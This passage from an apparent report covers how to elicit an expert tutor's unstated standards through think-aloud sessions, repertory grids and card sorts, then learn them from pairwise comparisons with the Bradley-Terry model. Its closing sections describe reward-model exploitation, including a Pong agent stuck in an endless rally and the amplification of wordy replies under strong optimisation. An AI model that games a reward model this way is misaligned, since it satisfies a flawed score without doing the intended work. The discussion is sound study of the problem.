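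The same article has evidence that people report much better on a specific judgment as they make it. In one card-sorting experiment, people gave reasons consistent with where they had put the card on all but 2 of 1,962 trials. In another, they put the card where they had said they would on all but 11 of 34,408 trials. These tasks were artificial and had simple rules. Consistency is also a weaker standard than truth, since a person can act on a stated rule and still be influenced by something else.

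This reply defends only reports of what someone attended to during a particular task, spoken at the time or immediately afterwards. It doesn't defend general statements such as "I always look for replies that make the child think", which is the form most written criteria take. Ericsson and Simon wanted researchers to generalise from many specific reports themselves. Their argument also applies to the what-if questions in the critical decision method. If an interviewer asks the tutor what she would have done had the pupil answered 66, she can't answer from memory and has to make a new judgment. That judgment may be useful in a specification, but it doesn't show what she was thinking about the pupil's actual answer, 99.

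Thinking aloud also misses much of an expert's skill. The theory itself predicts that experts will have little or nothing to report when they recognise something familiar or carry out a well-practised step. De Groot noticed that chess grandmasters often failed to mention the information that led them straight to a move. Later studies found that experts do voice a good deal of planning, evaluation and reasoning, so their work isn't wholly automatic. But the tutor may say "not sixty-six" and be unable to explain how she knew that this pupil was guessing. As the psychologist Karl Duncker wrote in 1945, "a protocol is relatively reliable only for what it positively contains".

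Even a sincere written rule can leave out some of what its writer knows. Ericsson and Simon describe a 1970s experiment in which people learned a concept, wrote down their rule for it and sorted a set of examples. A week later they sorted the examples again using only the written rule, and strangers sorted them using the same rule. The writers' second sorting agreed better with the strangers' sorting than with their own first one, so they had originally known something that the rule did not contain. The differences were small, and the rules averaged only about eight words.

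Ericsson and Simon's disagreement with Nisbett and Wilson was narrower than it looked. Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people know what they are attending to, what they plan and what intermediate results they reach, which is most of what a think-aloud session records. The encyclopaedia article *Introspection illusion* reports that Wilson conceded in 2002 that the 1977 claims had gone too far. Ericsson and Simon admitted that the experiments hadn't been designed to measure what people remembered of their thinking, and called for new ones that were. Their theory is also hard to refute with old results, because anyone can explain a false report by supposing that the person never attended to the right information.

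### Markers who grade first and consult the criteria later

Bloxham, Boyd and Orr (2011) asked university lecturers to think aloud as they graded students' work. The lecturers seemed to judge each piece as a whole, then use the written criteria to justify the grade. If so, a developer who built a rubric from the university's criteria might miss much of what had determined the grade.

However, the reports can't show how much the criteria mattered. A lecturer who has applied the same criteria for years may no longer need to think about them, so they could shape her judgment without appearing in the transcript. Or she may mention the official criteria because she knows a researcher is listening and feels she should. A better test would be whether scores on the criteria predict the grades lecturers give to new work. Other researchers have studied markers using repertory grids, a case-comparison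 technique covered in the next section.

### Thinking aloud or looking back

In 1989 Beth Crandall compared thinking aloud with the critical decision method. She warned that unstructured think-aloud sessions may lead analysts to focus on the parts of a job that fit if-then rules and to miss tacit knowledge and what experts have learned to perceive. Ericsson and Simon's theory gives a reason to expect this, since a calculation produces intermediate results that an expert can voice, whereas instantly recognising a cue may produce none.

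An interviewer can ask about such a cue directly, but the expert's answer is then partly a reconstruction. Interviews may therefore yield more cues than think-aloud recordings, but with less certainty about each. To tell which method is better, the analyst would need to check the cues against new cases as well as count them.

The two methods can also be combined. Clewley, Dodd and colleagues (2019), in *Eliciting Expert Knowledge to Inform Training Design*, reviewed 20 articles on eliciting expertise in complex settings and found no agreed best method. For bomb-disposal experts, they propose starting with documents and theory, then using repertory grids and interviews about past incidents, and finally having the experts think aloud in simulated scenarios to check the earlier findings. They had not yet tried this sequence. For the tutor, it would mean interviewing her about memorable lessons,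 then checking whether she mentions the same cues when she thinks aloud while judging ordinary replies.

### Automatic collection and coding

Think-aloud studies have traditionally been small because transcribing and coding take a long time. Wurgaft and colleagues automated both. They recruited 640 people to think aloud online while playing the number game. Software checked every 20 seconds whether each person was talking enough and prompted those who weren't. A speech-recognition model transcribed the recordings, and a language model turned each transcript into a diagram of the calculations the person had tried. After the team removed irrelevant recordings and other unusable data, 4,947 trials from 541 people remained.

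Two of the researchers coded 50 trials by hand, which took each of them 8 hours and 15 minutes on average. At that pace, one person would have needed 816 hours to code the whole set. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model they chose, coded it in under two hours for $74. All seven models they tested agreed with the human coders less than the humans agreed with each other, although the best came fairly close. Newer models would probably do better.

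Tutoring transcripts would be harder to code than those from the number game. In the game, a program can check whether a calculation is correct and whether the player had those numbers available, and the team used such checks to make the model correct its own coding. A program can't determine whether "bit of a giveaway" criticizes the content or the tone. A project could have people code a sample of the tutor's transcripts, compare the model's codes with theirs, and use the model on the remaining transcripts only for the codes on which they agree. The automatic reminders also need care, because a tutor may fall silent when she is thinking hardest.

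### Adding a questioner

Ericsson and Simon's experimenter stays silent, but in *BC Protocol*, Zou and Xu (2026) have a questioner and an expert talk as equals about one of the expert's judgments. They want to produce chains of thought, written-out reasoning that developers can use to train language models. Experts writing alone tend to skip steps that seem obvious to them, so Zou and Xu choose a questioner who knows the subject well enough to follow but not well enough to fill in the skipped steps.

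The questioner has no script and listens for missing steps. When the expert pauses, he may ask what would follow if an unstated assumption were false. With the tutor, he might ask whether she would still prefer the reply that asks a question if the lesson had one minute left. He also decides when to stop, because experts tend to stop too early when the answer seems obvious to them, and too much questioning produces rationalisations. Afterwards the pair transcribe the conversation and remove the small talk and follow-up questions, but keep the expert's hesitations and changes of mind.

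Zou and Xu tested the method on judgments about fiction. They produced 20 samples through about three hours of conversation, and the expert wrote another 20 alone on the same topics. Three language models (GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) scored the samples from 1 to 5 without being told which method had produced them.

| Quality | Conversation | Writing alone |
|---|---|---|
| Naturalness of the reasoning | 4.80 | 1.30 |
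| Information density | 3.02 | 4.07 |
| Completeness of the reasoning | 2.91 | 2.63 |
| Unstated premises made explicit | 2.85 | 2.88 |
| Claims tested by changing a premise | 1.50 | 1.20 |

Only the differences in naturalness and information density were statistically significant. The naturalness result is less impressive than it looks, because the scoring instructions defined naturalness as signs of trial and error, hesitation and self-correction. People leave these signs when they speak and remove them when they write, and the editing rules preserved them. The experiment also switched from writing to speech and added a partner at the same time, so a recording of the expert talking alone might have scored nearly as well. Zou and Xu expect speech without a partner to keep more of these signs than writing does.

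Zou and Xu were also the pair in the experiment, with Zou as the questioner and Xu as the expert. Xu therefore knew what the study was meant to show when he wrote the samples for comparison. Only models judged the results, and a standard measure of agreement between the three was close to zero on four of the five qualities. Zou and Xu attribute the low figure for naturalness to the lack of variation within each group. That explanation works only if they calculated agreement separately for each group, because the scores varied greatly across all 40 samples. Each model did give the conversations much higher average scores for naturalness than the comparison samples.

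The whole conversation is Level 3 in Ericsson and Simon's terms, because the expert is constructing an account for someone else. It may still be useful for training, and Zou and Xu leave it to a companion paper to test whether a model learns more from it. The score in the table most relevant to unstated standards is the one for making premises explicit, and three hours of questioning gave no measurable advantage on it. Zou and Xu suggest that their scoring instructions may have credited technical terms as explanations, or that this expert already spells out more than most when he writes.

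## Asking experts how cases differ

In Zou and Xu's experiment, the expert explained one judgment at a time. An expert who can't define good work may still be able to say how several cases differ.

If an interviewer asks the tutor what makes a reply good, she has to search her memory with no case to prompt her. A narrower question brings in the interviewer's own idea of what matters. UXmatters' *The Repertory Grid* (2007) gives the example that people asked whether a website is trustworthy can answer and give reasons, even if trust plays no part in how they judge sites of that kind. Similarly, the tutor could answer "Is this reply friendly?", and friendliness could end up in the rubric only because the interviewer thought of it.

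### Kelly's repertory grid

The psychologist George Kelly published the repertory grid in 1955, along with a theory that people make sense of the world through contrasts, which he called constructs. He thought we can't know what something is without knowing what it contrasts with. Murray and Sharpling's *What traits do academics value in student writing?* gives the example of someone who says that Tokyo is safe whereas New York is not. Safety is one of the constructs this person uses to tell cities apart.

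To build a grid, the analyst chooses a set of cases, shows the expert three of them, and asks how two are alike but different from the third. The tutor might say that two replies "still leave the child a job". The analyst then asks her to describe the opposite in her own words, and she says that the third reply "hands it over". The analyst needs both ends of the contrast, called poles, because one word can belong to several constructs. A tutor who says "gentle" may mean "not harsh" or "not demanding", and a model trained to be undemanding would be a poor teacher.

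The analyst repeats this with other sets of three until the expert offers no new constructs. The expert then rates every case on every construct and gives each case an overall rating.

### A grid for the answer 99

The grid below is an illustration. The tutor has compared five replies to the pupil who answered 99:

- Reply A asks what 6 times 9 is, and what you get when you add 2.
- Reply B works through both steps and gives 56.
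- Reply C says to multiply before adding, and asks for a new answer.
- Reply D says "not quite" and asks the pupil to look at the numbers again.
- Reply E gives 54 for 6 times 9 and asks the pupil to add the 2.

| Construct (1 / 5) | A | B | C | D | E | Distance from overall rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands over the answer / makes the pupil find it | 4 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Long / brief | 3 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 6 |
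| Brusque / warm | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 9 |
| Muddled / clear | 4 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 11 |
| **Overall (poor / good)** | 5 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 | |

The last column shows how closely each construct follows the overall rating. The analyst takes the absolute difference between the two ratings of each reply and adds up the five differences. For the first construct this gives 1 + 0 + 2 + 1 + 0 = 4, the smallest total. Because the tutor may prefer the other end of a scale, the analyst also tries reversing each one, but no reversed scale gives a total below 7.

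The reply she likes least is both warm and very clear, so warmth and clarity, though easy to think of for a rubric, are poor guides here. Brevity is a better guide, but possibly only because the longest reply gives away the most and the shortest gives away the least.

Replies A and C have identical ratings on all four constructs, yet the tutor gives one a 5 and the other a 2, so she must care about something the grid doesn't contain. The analyst puts the two replies side by side and asks how they differ. "C is what I'd send to a child who'd put 66," she says. Her answer supplies a fifth construct, "fits the usual mistake / fits this pupil's mistake". The interview about her past decision turned up the same cue, but here the analyst could tell from the ratings and scores that a construct was missing, without knowing anything about teaching arithmetic.

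### Asking why a construct matters

Once a construct appears to matter, the analyst can ask the expert why, and then why that reason matters. This technique is called laddering. In this illustration, the analyst asks why the pupil should find the answer. "Because then I can see what they've understood," the tutor says, and she needs to see that to decide what to teach next. While thinking aloud, she had given a different reason, that children remember what they work out themselves. The two reasons can favour different replies. A tutor who wants to see what a pupil has understood might ask how they got 99, whereas one who wants the pupil to remember might set another sum.

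The analyst can also go down the ladder by asking the expert how she can tell that a reply makes the pupil find the answer. "There's a number they have to write that I haven't written," she says. Someone could check a reply against that, so it could go into a rubric almost unchanged. The reasons further up the ladder suit a constitution better. Like the explanation she gave while thinking aloud, they need checking against her verdicts.

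In *Eliciting Expertise*, Shadbolt describes a related technique, the laddered grid, in which the analyst and the expert draw a map of the field together. The analyst asks for examples of a class, alternatives to an item, what several items have in common, and the key difference between two items. In one session, a geologist had grouped dolerite and granodiorite as medium-grained rocks. When asked for the key difference between them, he named the amount of quartz, then classified eight rocks by it.

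### Changing one feature at a time

The grid can't show whether the tutor values brevity for itself, because the brief replies also tend to leave the pupil more to do. To find out, the analyst can write pairs of replies that differ in a single feature, like the minimal pairs in linguistics, where one sound separates two words, such as "bat" and "pat". In one pair, the replies could have the same length and tone, but only one would state the result. In another, both replies could leave the pupil the same work, but one would be twice as long. If the tutor has a firm preference in the first pair and none in the second, brevity probably doesn't matter to her.

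These pairs are hard to write because changing one feature can change another. Deleting "56" from a reply also makes it shorter, and adding a question to restore the length makes it sound more conversational. The analyst should ask the tutor what other differences she sees between the replies before relying on her choice.

Borderline cases show where a standard begins to apply. To find them, the analyst starts with a reply that the tutor rejects and changes it in small steps until she accepts it. In this illustration, the tutor rejects a reply that gives 56 and one that gives 54 and leaves the pupil to add 2. She accepts a reply that asks for 6 times 9, so her verdict changes when the pupil has to do the multiplication. The analyst can then change the situation instead of the reply. The tutor accepts the reply that gives 54 if the pupil has already worked out that number earlier in the chat,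 because repeating it gives nothing away.

The what-if questions in the critical decision method are a spoken version of this, but a written case lets the expert judge an actual reply instead of predicting how she would judge one. The starting point can affect which replies she accepts, so the analyst should also start from a reply she accepts and make it worse until she rejects it.

Borderline work is similarly useful when experts think aloud. When the official criteria don't clearly settle a grade, the assessor has to rely on something else, and may mention it. *Holistic judgement of a borderline vocationally related portfolio* describes assessors thinking aloud as they judged a student portfolio already known to lie between a pass and a merit. It also describes a separate repertory grid interview about the grading criteria.

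### Card sorts, and how the methods compare

A card sort is quicker than a grid. The expert sorts cards, each showing one case, into piles. According to *Making Sense of Card Sorting* (2005), she chooses the grouping and names the piles in an open sort, while the researcher usually supplies the categories in a closed sort. In a repeated sort, she regroups the same cards by a new criterion each time until she runs out of ideas. The researcher can then pick two cards at random and ask how they differ, which often helps her think of another criterion.

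In Shadbolt's example, a geologist sorted 18 igneous rocks into piles seven times, by properties such as grain size, colour and density. The sorts separated most of the rocks, but dunite, lherzolite and peridotite landed in the same pile every time. As with replies A and C, the next step would be to ask the expert how these three rocks differ.

Shadbolt warns that experts often apply a distinction inconsistently or leave out important exceptions. His own examples show why results need checking. Dacite is fine-grained in the card sort but medium-grained in the laddered-grid session, although the two may have involved different geologists. He also advises recording the card sort, since experts make many useful remarks while sorting.

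Much of the experimental evidence on these methods comes from a group at the University of Nottingham. *The efficacy of knowledge elicitation techniques* (Burton, Shadbolt and colleagues, 1990) compared structured interviews, card sorts, laddered grids and protocol analysis, which includes think-aloud studies. It tested the methods in two fields where experts classify things, with eight experts in each. Protocol analysis was the least efficient of the four, although it was in common use.

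That result supports using sorting and laddering rather than think-aloud recordings when time is short, but the study didn't directly test Kelly's grid, which was not among the four methods. The experts' task was also classification, which suits methods built on categories. Think-aloud recordings might do better with tutors, because deciding how much help to give is less like classification.

The study also reported that people who knew nothing about a field produced plausible knowledge bases from common sense alone when they went through elicitation. So the tutor's constructs, like her reasons, need to be compared with those of someone who has never taught, to see which set better predicts her verdicts on new replies.

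In *Comparing knowledge elicitation techniques*, Schweickert, Burton and colleagues tried a structured interview, a card sort and a game of twenty questions with experts on lighting for industrial inspection. Shadbolt cites this study as finding that an expert's opinion of a technique is no guide to its value. He reports that experts may feel they are performing badly when they sort cards, but that the results are as good as those from interviews and observation, and sometimes better.

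Nicholson (1992), in *Knowledge Acquisition for Knowledge-Based Systems*, tested the repertory grid. Volunteers used software to record what they knew about a field in two ways, by completing a grid and by describing a small set of examples. They also classified separate test cases, and Nicholson compared how well each version predicted their judgments. The two methods were equally accurate, but the grid took more effort. Nicholson thought part of the extra effort came from faults in the technique that could probably be fixed.

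A grid may not be worth the extra time, then, for an expert who can already describe good and bad examples. Its advantage should be greatest for an expert who can't, though Nicholson's experiment didn't test that case.

### Markers with different standards

Researchers can also use grids to compare experts with one another. *Let's stop the pretence of consistent marking* (Bloxham, den Outer and colleagues, 2016) used a form of the repertory grid to find out what 24 experienced university assessors in four subjects noticed when telling pieces of student work apart. The assessors differed in which criteria they used, how they ranked them and how they scored work on them. Earlier research had suggested that markers who agree on a grade may have different reasons for it. Bloxham and colleagues concluded that some inconsistency is inevitable in judgments this complex.

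A developer who averages several tutors' overall ratings would miss these differences. If two tutors share a construct but score the same reply differently, they can discuss examples until they agree on what deserves a 4. If one of them cares about warmth and the other doesn't, more examples may not help, and the overseer has to decide whether warmth should count.

Murray and Sharpling combined contrasts with ranking. Five lecturers each compared six student essays in every possible pair, 15 pairs in all. For each pair, the lecturers immediately picked the better essay, and the researchers then asked them to describe how the two differed rather than evaluate the difference. Choosing first keeps the need to give reasons from distorting the choice, as it may have done in the jam study.

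The weaker essays lacked the stronger ones' qualities and also had faults of their own. Lecturers complained of poor introductions, formulaic writing and vague language. Comparing good work with bad can therefore supply criteria for what an answer should avoid. Mahmoud and colleagues found few such criteria in rubrics.

The researchers' own constructs came back in when they grouped the comments. They could have put "sense of knowledgeability" under either use of sources or persuasiveness, and had to choose one. An analyst can reduce this problem by asking the expert to do the grouping. (A later section covers methods in which a language model reads the contrasts and proposes the criteria.)

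### Criteria that change during grading

Experts may also change their criteria as they look at more cases. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, called this criteria drift. They found that people need criteria to grade a model's outputs, but work out those criteria by grading. They connected this with earlier research on instructors, who often update a rubric as they see more students' mistakes.

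In their study, nine people who build products with language models used EvalGen, a tool that suggests criteria, collects thumbs-up and thumbs-down grades, and selects automatic checks that agree with those grades. The outputs they graded came from GPT-3.5 Turbo, which had to pick out up to three well-known people or things from each of 100 tweets, describe each one in a sentence, and leave out hashtags.

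Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two participants, for instance, began by failing any output that included something other than a proper noun. After seeing more outputs, they wanted to require only that most of the items be proper nouns. Another participant said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it," when deciding whether "Nike" was acceptable if the tweet contained "#Nike".

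Two participants graded some outputs before choosing any criteria, and both found this useful. Another participant said afterwards that the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples first. But grading first didn't stop people from refining their criteria later, and they sometimes went back to change grades.

Participants could change their minds without it showing in their grades. One participant twice gave a bad grade to an output they didn't think was bad, to stay consistent with earlier grades. Similar criteria could also mean different things to different people. Everyone had a criterion against hashtags, but one person didn't want "Nike" to appear at all if it came from a hashtag, while another objected only to the # sign. Both got the same automatic check, which matched the second person's grades but not the first's.

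### Discovery or reaction

When an expert changes a criterion, she may have discovered something she would have cared about all along, or she may be reacting to the outputs she happened to see. The question about "#Nike" looks like a discovery, since the original criterion didn't cover the case. Relaxing "all proper nouns" to "most" looks more like a reaction, because the participants lowered the standard after seeing what the model produced. If a better model had written the outputs, they might have kept the stricter version. A developer who put the relaxed version into a specification would be holding the next model to a standard based on the current model's limitations.

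Shankar and colleagues doubt that people's criteria would settle with more time, because participants were adapting their criteria to the outputs they saw. They question whether there is a fixed set of correct labels to elicit. That is plausible, but the evidence comes from single sessions in which participants used the tool for up to 40 minutes, and most worked on a task the researchers had chosen. Experts judging work in their own field might have steadier standards.

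In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) asked experts in nutrition and mathematics teaching, as well as ordinary users and five language models, to write criteria for three tasks in a field, first from the prompt alone and again after seeing an output. The criteria drifted in this study too, and all three groups converged on features explicitly present in the outputs.

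This convergence among groups with very different knowledge suggests that many of the later criteria were reactions to the replies. But the experts also wrote criteria in response to errors, and an expert who spots a false statement is probably applying a standard she already had. The experts often wrote their most distinctive criteria, such as those meant to prevent misconceptions, when they read the prompt. An analyst should therefore get the tutor's first list before showing her any replies and keep it with the revised one, so that she can later explain each change.

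Too few outputs can also make criteria too narrow. In *EvalAssist* (Ashktorab, Johnson and colleagues, 2025), 15 practitioners carried out 131 evaluations across six tasks and refined their criteria partly by making them more specific to the task. The researchers recommend showing people varied contexts to keep criteria from becoming too narrow. The tutor's fifth construct came from one unusual answer, so she needs to see replies to other mistakes before anyone turns it into a general criterion.

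A tutor who revises a criterion may have discovered a standard or may only be reacting to one model's habits. The best way to tell is to apply the old and new versions to outputs from a different model. If the tutor still prefers the new version's verdicts, the revision is more than a reaction to the first model's habits.

### Cases, constructs and trade-offs

Comparing cases doesn't reveal features that all of them share. All five replies in the grid are truthful and polite, so neither quality became a construct, though the tutor would reject a reply that said 6 times 9 is 56. The set needs some bad replies, including ones with mistakes that models make and human tutors don't. Clewley and colleagues propose having bomb-disposal experts compare routine incidents as well as unusual ones. The analyst then maps the resulting constructs to a prepared list, with an open category for anything the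 list doesn't cover.

An expert can also find a difference among any three cases if she thinks the interviewer wants one. The tutor might point out that two replies begin with a question, even though she has never cared how a reply begins. Before rejecting a construct that sounds trivial, the analyst should check whether it helps to predict the tutor's verdicts on new replies. It also helps to let her say she has run out of differences.

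Even a complete list of constructs doesn't show how she trades one off against another. Reply D leaves the pupil more to find than reply A, but A is much warmer, and she prefers A. The reason may be A's warmth, or she may think D offers too little help. With five constructs and only five replies, many weightings would reproduce her overall ratings equally well. Narrowing them down would require her to judge many more replies in which the constructs conflict. She can do this by choosing the better of two replies, without giving a reason.

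## Learning a standard from pairwise comparisons alone

People recognise acceptable behaviour far better than they can formally describe it, as *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) points out. Learning from the tutor's choices alone makes use of this difference, but it also discards any reasons she could have given, which causes several of the method's failures.

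### From school essays to a backflip

In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone observed that people can tell two things apart more reliably than they can rate one alone. Education researchers built on this idea in comparative judgment, where assessors repeatedly pick the better of two pieces of student work and a statistical model turns their choices into a ranking. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies which found that comparative judgment made the grading of complex work such as essays more reliable, that assessors found it less demanding, and that it could compete with ordinary marking on labour costs. Advocates of comparative judgment add that assessors can reward qualities nobody listed beforehand, such as creativity or depth of analysis.

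Critics reply that assessors can agree with each other and still be wrong, for example if they all respond to a surface feature that is only loosely related to quality. Marking with rubrics can also produce high agreement, so reliability alone doesn't favour either method. Researchers in mathematics education have checked comparative judgments against ordinary examination marks, but tutoring replies have no such marks to check against. (Yang and colleagues' own experiment with lawyers, and the part that length played in it, come in a later section.)

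In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used comparisons to train software in behaviour that a person can recognise but may be unable to demonstrate, such as a backflip by a simulated one-legged robot. The robot began by moving at random. A person watched two clips, each one or two seconds long, and chose the one that looked more like a backflip. A reward model learned to predict these choices, and reinforcement learning trained the robot to earn higher scores from the model. The person then compared new clips of the improved robot.

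After about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour, the robot could do one backflip after another and land upright. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the team also spent two hours writing a reward formula by hand, which produced a less elegant flip. The researchers made the comparisons and judged the result themselves, so the backflip demonstrates the method but doesn't measure how well it works. Better evidence comes from eight simulated robotics tasks with known scores, where training on 700 human comparisons worked nearly as well as training on the true score.

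### The Bradley-Terry model

The link between choices and scores in this work is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each reply a score r, and assumes that

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

If reply A scores 1.1 more than reply B, then e^(−1.1) is about 0.33, and the probability that the tutor chooses A is 1 / 1.33, or 0.75. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and a difference of 3 gives 0.95. In chess, the difference between two players' ratings predicts who will win in a similar way.

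Nobody knows the scores at the start, so training has to find them. Each comparison adds a loss of

−ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

and training adjusts the reward model to make the total as small as possible. Suppose the model currently scores A 1.1 above B. If the tutor chooses A, the loss is 0.29. If she chooses B, it is 1.39, and the adjustment is correspondingly larger. The reward model is usually a neural network that reads the conversation and the reply, so it can also score replies that nobody has compared.

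Only differences between scores affect the predictions, so adding 10 to every score doesn't change them. The model can therefore learn that one reply is better than another without learning whether either is acceptable. If two replies both tell the pupil that 6 times 9 is 56, the tutor can still pick one, but her choice won't show that she would have sent neither.

The model also treats all inconsistency alike. The tutor might choose A over B three times out of four because she sometimes clicks the wrong button, or because A suits three-quarters of her pupils. The fitted difference is 1.1 in both cases.

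### How little one comparison carries

Information theory measures how much an answer reduces uncertainty, in bits. If both replies were equally likely to be the tutor's favourite beforehand, her choice resolves one bit at most. If her choice matches her real preference only 75% of the time, some uncertainty remains:

−0.75 log₂ 0.75 − 0.25 log₂ 0.25 ≈ 0.81 bits.

She has therefore supplied about 0.19 bits. A choice that the developer could have predicted supplies even less. The 900 "bits of feedback" that OpenAI says the backflip needed are therefore an upper limit. At 0.19 bits each, 900 comparisons would carry about 170 bits.

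Twenty replies can be ranked in about 2.4 × 10^18 orders. Even without errors, a comparison is guaranteed to rule out at most half of the orders still possible. Halving the number 61 times would leave more than one order, so a full ranking needs at least 62 comparisons in the worst case. If each comparison gave only 0.19 bits of information, a reliable ranking would need more than 300.

Developers can learn more from the same annotation effort by choosing which pairs to show. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (2025) found that its method of choosing pairs gave better rankings than random pairs when annotation was virtually unlimited. Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models and showed people the pairs the models disagreed on most, but on some tasks this worked worse than choosing at random.

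A reward model relies on the assumption that replies with similar features deserve similar scores. A few hundred choices can therefore be used to score many replies that nobody ranked, but the method depends on picking out the right features.

### Features that always go together

Suppose the tutor cares about how well a reply is reasoned, but in every pair she sees, the better-reasoned reply is also longer. Let the reward be a × reasoning + b × length, and suppose the two replies always differ by one unit of each. The difference in reward is then a + b. We can estimate this sum from her choices, but not a and b separately.

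| What the model learned | a | b | P(better-reasoned reply wins) when it is longer | P(better-reasoned reply wins) when it is shorter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only reasoning matters | 1.1 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Both matter equally | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Only length matters | 0 | 1.1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

All three models fit the training data equally well, and a million more pairs of the same kind wouldn't distinguish them. Their predictions differ only when the shorter reply is better reasoned. The solution, as with brevity in the tutor's grid, is to show her pairs like that.

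*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz et al., 2026) gives the example of a person who always prefers a large red box to a small blue one. A reward model that has learned only about colour makes no errors until it compares a small red box with a large blue one.

Length remains a practical problem. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *CDRRM*, list a bias towards wordy answers among the persistent faults of models used as judges. They report results on RM-Bench, a test where the more detailed and heavily formatted answer is the better one in easy pairs and the worse one in hard pairs. Four of the five conventional reward models they list got 82% to 92% of the easy pairs right but only 45% to 51% of the hard ones, about the same as guessing. Models that write out an analysis before judging often did better, and one fell only from 91.7% on easy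 pairs to 76.1% on hard ones. The bias therefore isn't inevitable, but a good average score can hide it.

### Pooling people with different reasons

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a person's choice but isn't in the reward model's input, such as the person's identity. In the paper's illustration, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on its customers' choices. Most customers have high incomes and prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, which is aid for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention the grant less, which slightly helps the majority and seriously harms the students who need it.

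They proved that Bradley-Terry training ranks answers by their Borda count when data is unlimited and each answer can be given any score. The Borda count, which comes from an eighteenth-century voting rule, is the average probability that an answer beats the others. Ranking this way can have surprising effects. For example, suppose ten tutors rank three of the earlier replies. Six want the pupil to find the answer, and rank the replies A, C, B. The other four want the rule taught explicitly, and rank them C, B, A.

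| Reply | Wins against the other two | Borda count |
|---|---|---|
| A: asks for 6 times 9, then the total | 60% against B, 60% against C | 0.60 |
| B: works through the sum and gives 56 | 40% against A, 0% against C | 0.20 |
| C: says to multiply first, then asks again | 40% against A, 100% against B | 0.70 |

The reward model puts C first, although six of the ten tutors think A is best. No tutor holds its full ranking of C, A, B. *AllotNet* (2026) warns of this outcome when developers fit one reward to judgments from many cultures. If the developer leaves out B, which no tutor ranks first, A beats C. Halpern and colleagues describe a related problem in which adding near-copies of one answer changes the scores of the others. This matters for language models because they produce many paraphrases of the same answer.

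C might be a sensible compromise, since nobody ranks it last, but that depends on how strongly each tutor feels, which the choices don't record. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that even unlimited comparisons can't in general recover people's average satisfaction. According to Halpern and colleagues, one comparison per person isn't enough to distinguish an indifferent group from one split between strong opposing views. Under certain assumptions, two per person are enough to recover the mix of views.

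Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested for hidden context in a public set of chatbot comparisons. Half the choices were for the more helpful answer and half for the more harmless one, but the data given to the reward model didn't label which was which. They trained models that predict a range of scores for each answer, and measured how much of the variation in scores the answers explained. This share was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 for the two combined. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer higher on 25.1% of prompts designed to elicit one. Scoring answers by the low end of their predicted range reduced this to 13.4%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%.

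Later work mostly tries to keep different standards separate. *MiCRo* (2025) replaces the single Bradley-Terry model with a mixture of several, weighted according to the prompt. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes models that share a small set of basic reward functions, so a few comparisons are enough to find a new person's weights. *PrefMoE* (2026) raised the number of annotators from 10 to 100 while keeping the total number of comparisons fixed. Single reward models got worse at simulated movement tasks, while a model with several specialised parts barely changed.

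A reward model trained on pooled comparisons should still learn some of the standards that experts share. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) proves that if everyone objects strongly enough to unsafe behaviour, a single reward model will rank safe behaviour above it, whatever else they disagree about. By the same argument, ten tutors who all reject wrong arithmetic could train a model to reject it. But the proof assumes unlimited data and relies on the Borda result. Real reward models use the same parameters to score every answer, and Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that simple models of this kind can reverse even a unanimous preference.

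Testing can also miss the disagreement. *Whose Gold?* (2026) found that two groups of annotators disagreed substantially about individual answers, yet ranked six language models identically. With ten models, the same amount of disagreement would have changed the ranking with probability 0.86. A developer should therefore record who made each choice and compare the tutors answer by answer.

Hidden context can also affect a single overseer's comparisons. The tutor chose her reply partly because this pupil had twice failed to explain an answer. If the reward model's input omits those earlier messages, the model will average her choices for this pupil with her choices for pupils who explain their answers readily.

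### Scores outside the compared range

A reward model is trained only on the kinds of replies people compared, but training the tutoring model on its scores changes the replies. Christiano and colleagues tested this by using only comparisons from the start of training. On the video game Pong, the resulting player sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so it kept up the same rally indefinitely. The comparisons in this test came from a program with access to the true score, so human error can't explain the failure. The early comparisons hadn't covered the situations the player later reached.

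A tutoring model might learn from a tutor's early comparisons that giving away less is better, and so answer every pupil with "What do you think?" The tutor would reject these answers at once, but only if someone showed them to her. Christiano and colleagues concluded that people need to keep comparing new behaviour while training continues. In 2026, Halpern and colleagues still treat generalisation as a central difficulty, because the comparisons cover only a few of the possible prompts, answers and people.

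### Exploiting the reward model

Even a small scoring error can matter if training favours high scores strongly enough. Developers usually reward high scores while penalising the model for moving too far from its original behaviour. In the ideal case, this weights the original probability of each reply by e^(βr), where r is the reply's score and β is larger when the penalty is weaker. Suppose two replies are equally good and equally likely, but the reward model scores the wordier one 0.1 too high. After training, the wordier reply is 1.1 times as likely as the other if β = 1, and about 148 times as likely if β = 50.

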